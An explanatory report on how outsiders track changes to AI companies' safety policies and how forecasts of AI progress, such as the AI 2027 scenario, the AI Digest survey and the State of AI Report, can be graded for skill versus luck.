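The two versions of the policy largely support Adler, because a general promise to test fine-tuned models became conditional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to run evaluations not only on base models but "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to adjust testing to the access people are likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.

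OpenAI still ran fine-tuning tests before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. For models that stay on OpenAI's servers, the new policy still calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses a request. Those tests keep refusals from hiding what the model can do, but they don't show how much more it could do after specialised training.

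The 2025 document's list of 12 changes omits the narrower promise on fine-tuning. The closest item mentions "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", which a reader would take for an improvement. OpenAI did list some reductions, including less emphasis on safety drills and the removal of persuasion from the risks it tracks. It introduced the list as "key changes", so it never claimed the list was complete.

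The list also omits a change to outside audits. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the list as a changelog.

OpenAI's public explanation does not address the fine-tuning change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as "targeted improvements" and the framework as "a living document". When a reporter asked about a separate story on shorter testing times, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee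 told Obsolete that even inside the company "I could never really tell what we had promised". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### How outsiders monitor policy pages

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Two dated copies of a policy are enough to prove that a company changed its wording, but proving a violation also requires knowing what the wording meant and what the company did, and companies often dispute both.

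Even a clear deletion can be hard to interpret. In March 2025 the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A scorekeeper should record both the deletion and the reply, and keep checking the commitments, because treating the deletion as a withdrawal would excuse the company from promises it says it still intends to keep.

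Since November 11, 2025, Open Terms Archive has used a server in Bremen, Germany, to copy 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. Comparing the copies dates an edit to within about half a day. But the archive can't recover anything that companies changed before it started, and a company may show a different page to readers in another country.

### What copies, hashes and change logs can prove

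A dated copy is good evidence of a page's wording at a certain time, if the reader trusts whoever made the copy, but it can't establish why the wording later changed. Someone who noticed that 1,716 of a broker's ratings had vanished might have suspected a cover-up, but the cause was apparently a clerk's typing.

The copy should be of the original file, because reformatted text is easier to search but can lose footnotes. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, for example, is in a footnote. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a public collection of AI policies, directs readers to another source for the authoritative text.

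Many monitors also publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash. If a scorekeeper publishes the hash of a policy today, anyone who receives the file in 2028 can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. A matching hash does not prove that the file came from the company, since a forger can also hash a fake document. A second, unconnected archive that saves the same page on the same day helps show where it came from.

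When two versions of a document have different hashes, the change may be trivial, so someone still has to read both. ConductAtlas (2026), a monitoring service, logged different hashes for the privacy policy of the AI company OpenRouter on July 7 and July 14, 2026. The only difference was that OpenRouter had removed the words "opens in new tab" from eight links.

A scorekeeper's own database needs the same protection. A separate hash for each past year of I/B/E/S would have changed as soon as an old rating disappeared. A single hash for all of I/B/E/S would have been useless, because every new rating would have changed it too. The scorekeeper can add corrections as new, dated entries beside the originals, so that readers can see both.

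A company's change log is useful because the company can't later deny the changes it lists, but finding changes missing from the log requires comparing the new document with the old one. Software that highlights differences helps little when a company has rewritten the whole document, as OpenAI did, because nearly every line is new. A more reliable method is to list every commitment in the old version and look for each one in the new version.

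None of these methods will detect a change in a model's behavior if the company doesn't edit a page. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested models directly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Their system, AI Watchman, uses more than 400 social issues to track what models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to write about. By repeating the tests over time, they found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced.

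## The AI 2027 scenario, graded by its authors and by others

In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with specific dates for how AI might develop over the next few years. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable models. During 2027 the models take over OpenBrain's programming and then its research, and each generation speeds up work on the next, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group now publishes as the AI Futures Project.

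AI 2027 gives dates and figures for test scores, company revenue, computing power and much else. Its authors complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and they hoped specific predictions would let people "evaluate years later who was right".

AI 2027 can't sensibly be graded as simply true or false. It has so many details that some were bound to be wrong, and it attaches no probabilities to them, which rules out a Brier score. The title is also easy to misread. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. They therefore decided to measure how quickly the world was moving along the scenario's path.

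### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, was the authors' first grading of the scenario and used evidence up to the end of 2025. It gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is matching the scenario's pace, 2 means that it is twice as fast, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

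The simplest case is an event that happens late. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a multiplier between 0.4 and 0.5, and the authors' figure was 0.44.

If a target has not been reached by its due date, one can compare the actual progress with the predicted progress. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%. The score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, which is about 0.19 of the predicted gain. The ratio is similar, about 0.15, if one uses a logarithmic scale to measure the fall in the share of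 unsolved problems, which went from 28% to 25.5% instead of 15%.

The date of the check matters more. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, still below the 88% that respondents to a separate forecasting survey had expected. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the score had risen by nine of the 13 predicted points in nine months instead of five, which gives a multiplier of just under 0.4. That is twice the earlier result, because a few good models came out in the autumn.

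### Fifteen predictions and one headline

In the February grading, overall progress on numerical measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure combines 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace.

The authors grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, to keep computing power from dominating. This gives 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, so it has almost half the weight in that mean. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight would need to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

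The authors preferred categories because they wanted to predict when AI will reach certain abilities, and they were most unsure how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. The seven computing predictions could have failed like any others, so they arguably still test how well the authors forecast. But counting them as seven separate successes exaggerates the achievement, because a forecaster who correctly guesses how fast companies will build data centers will probably get several of them right at once. Some of the verdicts on computing power are also uncertain. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but they described their uncertainty about this as "extremely wide", since companies keep the figures private.

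The choice of average has consequences, because the authors used the multiplier to redate the rest of the story. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence fills the year 2027, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51. The same arithmetic with the other averages gives these dates:

| Average used | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
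|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Authors' headline | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Single predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Single predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The last column spans almost a year and a half, although every row is based on the same 15 results. The authors then pushed their own dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

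### The wrong curve and the wrong starting point

Two of the items show that even a numerical prediction can leave room for argument about what the forecaster predicted.

METR measures how long a software task can be before AI models start to fail at it. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. AI 2027 predicted how this horizon would grow, but its published graph contained an error and rose too steeply. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve and 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published one.

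The corrected curve is the better test of whether the authors' reasoning was sound, but a public record should use the published curve, just as a stock analyst's old ratings shouldn't change when the broker adopts a new scale. The authors reported both numbers.

The other item is "AI software R&D uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software research. It had one of the worst scores, about 17%. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. After seeing the trial, they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

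Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI now speeds up research by a factor of 1.20 and predicts 1.40 by December, a rise of 0.20. The true figure turns out to have been 1.05 at the start and 1.23 in December. Uplift then rose by 0.03 if measured from the forecaster's mistaken starting point, a multiplier of 0.15, but by 0.18 if measured from the true one, a multiplier of 0.9.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh, because uplift had clearly grown during 2025. That is a reasonable complaint about a number labelled "pace". But the low score is still informative about when AI will reach a given level of uplift, because a lower starting point means more growth is needed to get there.

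### The grade rises

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that models had improved at programming faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo therefore moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

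In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. It used 75% as its working figure, which would mean the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027.

The change from 65% to 75% reflects changes to the list of items as well as faster progress. The authors dropped the mid-2025 predictions about test scores, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate. They also split uplift into two items, one for AI that the public can use and one for AI inside the companies. Retiring predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace of progress. But expired predictions matter most for judging how good the forecasters were, so a scorekeeper should keep them in a running total.

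Eli Lifland, one of the authors, mentioned in the same update having had a median forecast of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The scenario puts that milestone in March 2027, so Lifland's median implied that progress would average 40% of the scenario's pace or less. So far, AI progress has been slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected.

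Some of the scenario's numbers turned out too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a comparison of AI forecasts, Todd (2026) noted that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion. Todd ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but the ranking is not fully independent because Todd took the overall figure for the scenario, 70% to 90%, from its authors.

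By November the assessment of the uplift item had changed completely. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

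That conclusion relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the same reasoning gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. Outsiders also can't check everything behind the estimate, because *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Nine days later, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with the direction of the authors' update but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

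Later the same month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared the scenario's time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how long a task each company's models can handle in its own work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

Most of that gap, though, is between how models do on tests and how they do in real work. Naam also estimated how the same models would do on METR's tests, and those estimates were 33 and 41 times the companies' internal figures. By those estimates, the scenario was about three times too high (111/33 and 114/41) on the kind of test its curve was about. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, the world would be six or seven months behind the scenario. The rest of the gap is a serious objection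 to using test results to predict when AI will automate research, but it doesn't show that the curve was off by a factor of 100.

### An outside tracker of 53 predictions

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has been following the scenario too, and extracted 53 predictions from it, including many without numbers. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the consultant approves each change of status. About a year after the scenario came out, the results were as follows:

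| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The consultant reported in summary that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The 53 include 22 that had no clear verdict because they were either "emerging" or not yet testable. Of the other 31, 27 (87%) had favorable verdicts.

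Both percentages are correct, but the 51% figure in effect counts the 22 open predictions as failures, while the 87% figure leaves them out. Leaving them out is fair only if they will turn out about as well as the others. They may not, because predictions set in 2027 are bolder than those set in 2025 and can't be graded until later. If all 22 came true, the final score would be 92%. A scorekeeper can avoid the problem by reporting all three counts: 27 favorable, 4 unfavorable and 22 open.

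Calling 27 of the 53 predictions favorable is generous. Ten of the 27 were only on track and could still fail, only 14 had been confirmed, and three had happened early, which is also an error in a forecast about timing. One of the early ones was that a model would become a powerful hacker as a side effect of its other training. The scenario has this in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year before then that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws. The tracker also has no status for "wrong", so a prediction that misses its date counts only as behind.

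The consultant is independent of the authors, but the verdicts are less so, because the tracker uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points. Outsiders are not necessarily stricter than the authors. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, judged progress to be "roughly one month behind the scenario". Falling one month behind in six means moving at about 83% of the scenario's pace. The authors' figure of 65% implies that progress was about three months behind by the end of the year.

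### Grading the predictions without numbers

Alongside the 15 numerical items, the authors checked the scenario's descriptions sentence by sentence and concluded that most were on pace. These verdicts depend much more on judgment than the numerical grades do. AI 2027 predicted, for example, that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, and that the agents would struggle to become widely used. The authors marked this as correct, noting that OpenAI had launched its ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip. They also marked as correct a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, but added that it was already true when they wrote it and so was an easy prediction. Including easy predictions like this one makes "most were on pace" a poor summary of the scenario's accuracy.

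Authors can help interpret vague wording because they know what they meant. AI 2027 says that companies update their models "frequently" by late 2025. One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and wanted to give the prediction a B or B-minus. An author replied that this kind of continual learning appears in the scenario only in early 2027. Anyone can check that reply against the text, so it deserves more trust than an author's word alone.

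The authors also acknowledged errors. They had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but reported that the real lead was about zero to two months. In August they called their section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", partly because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort as the scenario describes. They also chose the lower average for their February headline, which counts against the suspicion that they were simply flattering themselves.

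Readers found problems the authors had missed. One noticed that companies now seem to release their best models within a month or so of building them, whereas the scenario suggested that OpenBrain would keep its best model to itself for much longer. An author agreed and admitted forgetting to include this. Another reader asked why so many statements about the model Agent-1 had passed, when the authors' graph implied that Agent-1 could handle tasks lasting between a week and a month and no such model existed yet.

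*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rated AI's ability to help with bioweapons "on track", citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's moves to stricter safety levels for biology. A third reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level, which is a precaution and not a finding that the model is dangerous. Some statements may be impossible to grade. In a comment on the forum copy, a reader argued that nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended, the way they measure test scores.

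Self-graders are also tempted to doubt a measure when they dislike the result. By August the scenario's biggest numerical miss was its prediction of how important the public would consider AI, which the authors had tied to a particular survey. The survey showed no increase. The authors left the miss in the score but wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader trusted the survey more than that impression, arguing that people who work on AI hear mostly from others interested in it. One of the authors conceded that someone with no other information should also trust the survey more.

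The authors could keep grading the scenario despite these problems, since they know it best and have done more to check it than most forecasters do with their own predictions. But it would help if someone else graded the descriptive passages, using the original text and before seeing what the authors thought. The authors could then comment beside each verdict, and readers could see where knowing the intended meaning had changed the grade.

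## Yearly AI forecasts, and how to tell skill from luck

AI 2027 gave no probabilities for its predictions, and nobody else answered the same questions at the same time, so its record is hard to compare with other people's. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people the same questions about the coming year and had them answer with numbers or probabilities. The State of AI Report has made between six and ten gradable predictions a year since 2018. Both records include some striking successes, but whether these show skill depends on how hard the questions were and how many separate chances the forecasters had to be wrong.

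### The AI 2025 survey

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the survey's results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had worked on AI or studied it, mostly for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The survey therefore tests people who already expected rapid progress.

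AI Digest asked for the best score on five tests by the end of 2025, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem:

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
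| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect in large part because of luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted that forecasts generally became more bullish after the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Pooling the two groups happened to give 40%.

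Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench and underestimated them on Cybench. Some reasoned that companies work especially hard on SWE-bench because they like to quote it when announcing a new model. The Cybench forecasts were too low partly because many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score that might attract scrutiny. So they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what their models could do.

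Forecasters' largest error in dollar terms was on revenue, which they underestimated about twofold. The starting figure AI Digest gave them was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, still nearly $9 billion too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold the following year.

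In the other four questions, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of a particular danger from its models. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Respondents gave 40% for persuasion, but nobody could resolve that question because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework.

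### What the Brier score rewards

The usual measure for probabilities like these is the Brier score. Each outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 on that question if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

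Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the first two happen but the third doesn't. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.047.

If the penalty is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, or 0.21 on average. If she reports 90%, her expected penalty rises to 0.25, because the penalty when the event doesn't happen grows to 0.81. Reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, if she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p.

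This works only for forecasters who care about their average score. Someone who wants to top a leaderboard or become famous for one bold call may still do better by exaggerating.

A hit rate alone gives forecasters no reason to report their confidence honestly, because a correct forecast made with 51% confidence gets the same credit as one made with 99%. It also rewards anyone who picks easy questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive on questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If only one in ten proposed AI laws passes, someone who knows nothing about AI can get a 90% hit rate by predicting that every one will fail.

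Easy questions lower a Brier score, just as skill does. Anyone who gives each sunrise a 99% chance will score 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. A scorekeeper can't tell from the score alone whether the forecaster was good or the questions were easy.

### Skilled compared with what?

The skill score deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. It is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. A result of 1 means perfection, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. Here is the three-question example again, with two possible baselines:

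| | Forecaster | Always 50% | Extended trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Second event | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Third event | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Brier score | 0.047 | 0.25 | 0.028 | |
| Forecaster's skill against this baseline | | 0.81 | −0.65 | |

The forecaster looks excellent next to a coin flip, but anyone who had simply extended the trend would have done better.

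The survey's three resolved questions about OpenAI's ratings show the same thing with real forecasts. The median probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% have a Brier score of 0.258. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the respondents' skill relative to that was −0.03. But a forecaster certain that no rating would change would have scored 1, the worst possible result, and against that baseline the respondents' skill was 0.74.

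Respondents answered the other seven questions with numbers rather than probabilities, but the formula also works with the size of the error. The next table compares the median forecast with a baseline of no change from the starting level.

| Question | Error of median forecast | Error of "no change" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.7 points | 16.7 points | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
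| OSWorld | 12.6 points | 48.1 points | 0.74 |
| Cybench | 20 points | 47 points | 0.57 |
| Company revenue | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points | 9.2 points | 0.23 |
| Public concern | 1.375 points | 0.175 points | −6.9 |

Respondents showed more skill here in forecasting revenue, the survey's most embarrassing miss, than in forecasting SWE-bench results. Their forecast of public concern would have been far more accurate if they had assumed no change.

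Predicting no change is a sensible baseline for public opinion, which usually moves slowly. It is too easy to beat for test scores, because AI models had been improving for years and hardly anyone expected them to stop. Extending the trend is a fairer baseline for scores, but someone has to choose which trend. Todd recalled that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts ended up halfway between the old pace and the new one, which turned out to be too low. The scorekeeper also has to choose how to extend the trend. If a score has just doubled from 10% to 20%, a straight line gives 30% next and a constant growth rate gives 40%. A scorekeeper who chooses between these after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look skilled or unskilled.

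One-off events such as a merger or a new law may have no trend to extend, so the natural baseline is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. What counts as similar is debatable. A scorekeeper judging a forecast that regulators will block a merger between two chip companies could look at all mergers, only very large ones, or only those between chip companies, and get three quite different rates.

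The median forecast of a crowd is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because it already reflects much of what people know, including trends and base rates. A market price is similar. ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability, gives forecasters the current market price on some of its questions, so they can match the market by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test still did worse than the price, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because, if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would pass a standard 5% test by luck.

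Most predictions by AI companies have no market price, and until recently it was expensive to get a good crowd forecast for each one. AI may have solved this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. So a scorekeeper could ask an AI model for a probability on the day a company makes a prediction, and store the answer as a baseline. Asking later would be much less useful, because the model might have read about the outcome.

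### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The State of AI Report's lead author, Nathan Benaich, grades his own predictions about an industry in which he has money at stake. His venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, backs AI companies. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far. It gives its accuracy as 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials.

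The rules are better than those of most forecasters who grade themselves. Each prediction is supposed to have a checkable outcome within about a year, and these forecasters say they never edit the original wording. They acknowledge that readers should be suspicious of partial grades.

That warning matters most for the latest round. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded partial, compared with eight of the previous 59. Accuracy for that year is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial counts as a failure, half a success or a success. One of the five was that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* says the opposition did become a major campaign issue, but grades the prediction partial because the November elections had not happened yet. Leaving it open would have been more accurate,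 since a partial is supposed to have failed one of its conditions.

Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. They were right to keep it as a miss, because a reader who had acted on the forecast would have been three years early, and a prediction that something will happen almost never fails if it has no deadline.

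The forecasters got 33 of 69 predictions right, or 48%. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is a fair point, and whether 48% is good depends almost entirely on how likely the events were. If they had an average chance of 25%, a forecaster with no skill would expect about 17 hits, and 33 would be very impressive. If the average chance was 50%, the same forecaster would expect 34 or 35.

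Nobody recorded those chances at the time, and the predictions vary a lot in difficulty. The 2024 State of AI Report made the bold prediction that a freely available model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. The report also predicted that challengers would fail to meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position in the chip market, and its scorecard lists this as a hit too. The no-change baseline would also have got the Nvidia prediction right, but the two hits count equally in the 48%.

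The lack of probabilities also rules out a Brier score. If the forecasters had written "30%" beside the o1 prediction and "90%" beside the one on Nvidia, readers could have seen which correct predictions they had thought unlikely. They could add probabilities next year with very little extra work.

### How much a small record can prove

Even if every prediction were equally hard, 69 predictions would be too few to measure a forecaster's skill precisely. For independent predictions, the standard error of a hit rate is the square root of h(1 − h)/n, where h is the hit rate and n is the number of predictions. For a hit rate of 48% on 69 predictions, this is about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors, or 12 points, in each direction, so a forecaster with a true long-run rate anywhere from 36% to 60% could plausibly have produced this record.

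A single year's score is much weaker evidence. With ten predictions and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 points either way, so the report's drop from 60% accuracy on its 2024 predictions to 45% on its 2025 predictions could easily be chance. Comparisons between topics are weaker still. By their own count in July 2026, the authors scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, with half credit for partly correct predictions, and concluded that they were better at predicting technology companies than governments. But the geopolitics score comes from four predictions, and turning one miss into a hit would raise it to 63%.

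These margins assume that the predictions succeed or fail independently, but AI predictions often depend on the same events. For example, a new training method that makes models much better may cause many forecasts about test scores, revenue, investment and demand for chips to come true together, while a loss of investor interest in AI would cause many to fail.

To adjust roughly for this, suppose the State of AI Report made nine predictions each year, and that results within a year had a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The variance of the hit rate is then 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 times as large. The 69 predictions carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 12 points to 19. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because eight years of results are too few to estimate the correlation well.

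The AI 2025 survey provides much less evidence than its 421 participants suggest, because its numerical questions cover only seven outcomes. Some participants gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the outcome. Across the seven questions, 77% of the 906 valid ranges did, which suggests that people were about as confident as they should have been. But the share varied by question, from 87% on SWE-bench to only 58% on revenue. If the three companies in the revenue question had grown a little more slowly, dozens more respondents would probably have been right about it.

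The seven outcomes aren't independent either. Epoch AI noted that scores on the five tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Forecasters can also share mistakes. The AI Futures Project pointed out that both AI 2027 and the survey's respondents had overestimated SWE-bench progress. Many of these people read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

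More years of forecasts would help tell skill from luck, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a second survey with AI Digest. But a scorekeeper needs almost 200 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Collecting that many would take about 20 years at ten predictions a year.

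### Superforecasters, experts and the public

Panels let a scorekeeper compare groups on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament in 2022. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Many stayed accurate for several years, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) treats as evidence of skill.

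By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
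| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh because these four questions were among the tournament's biggest surprises, and all depended on AI improving quickly.

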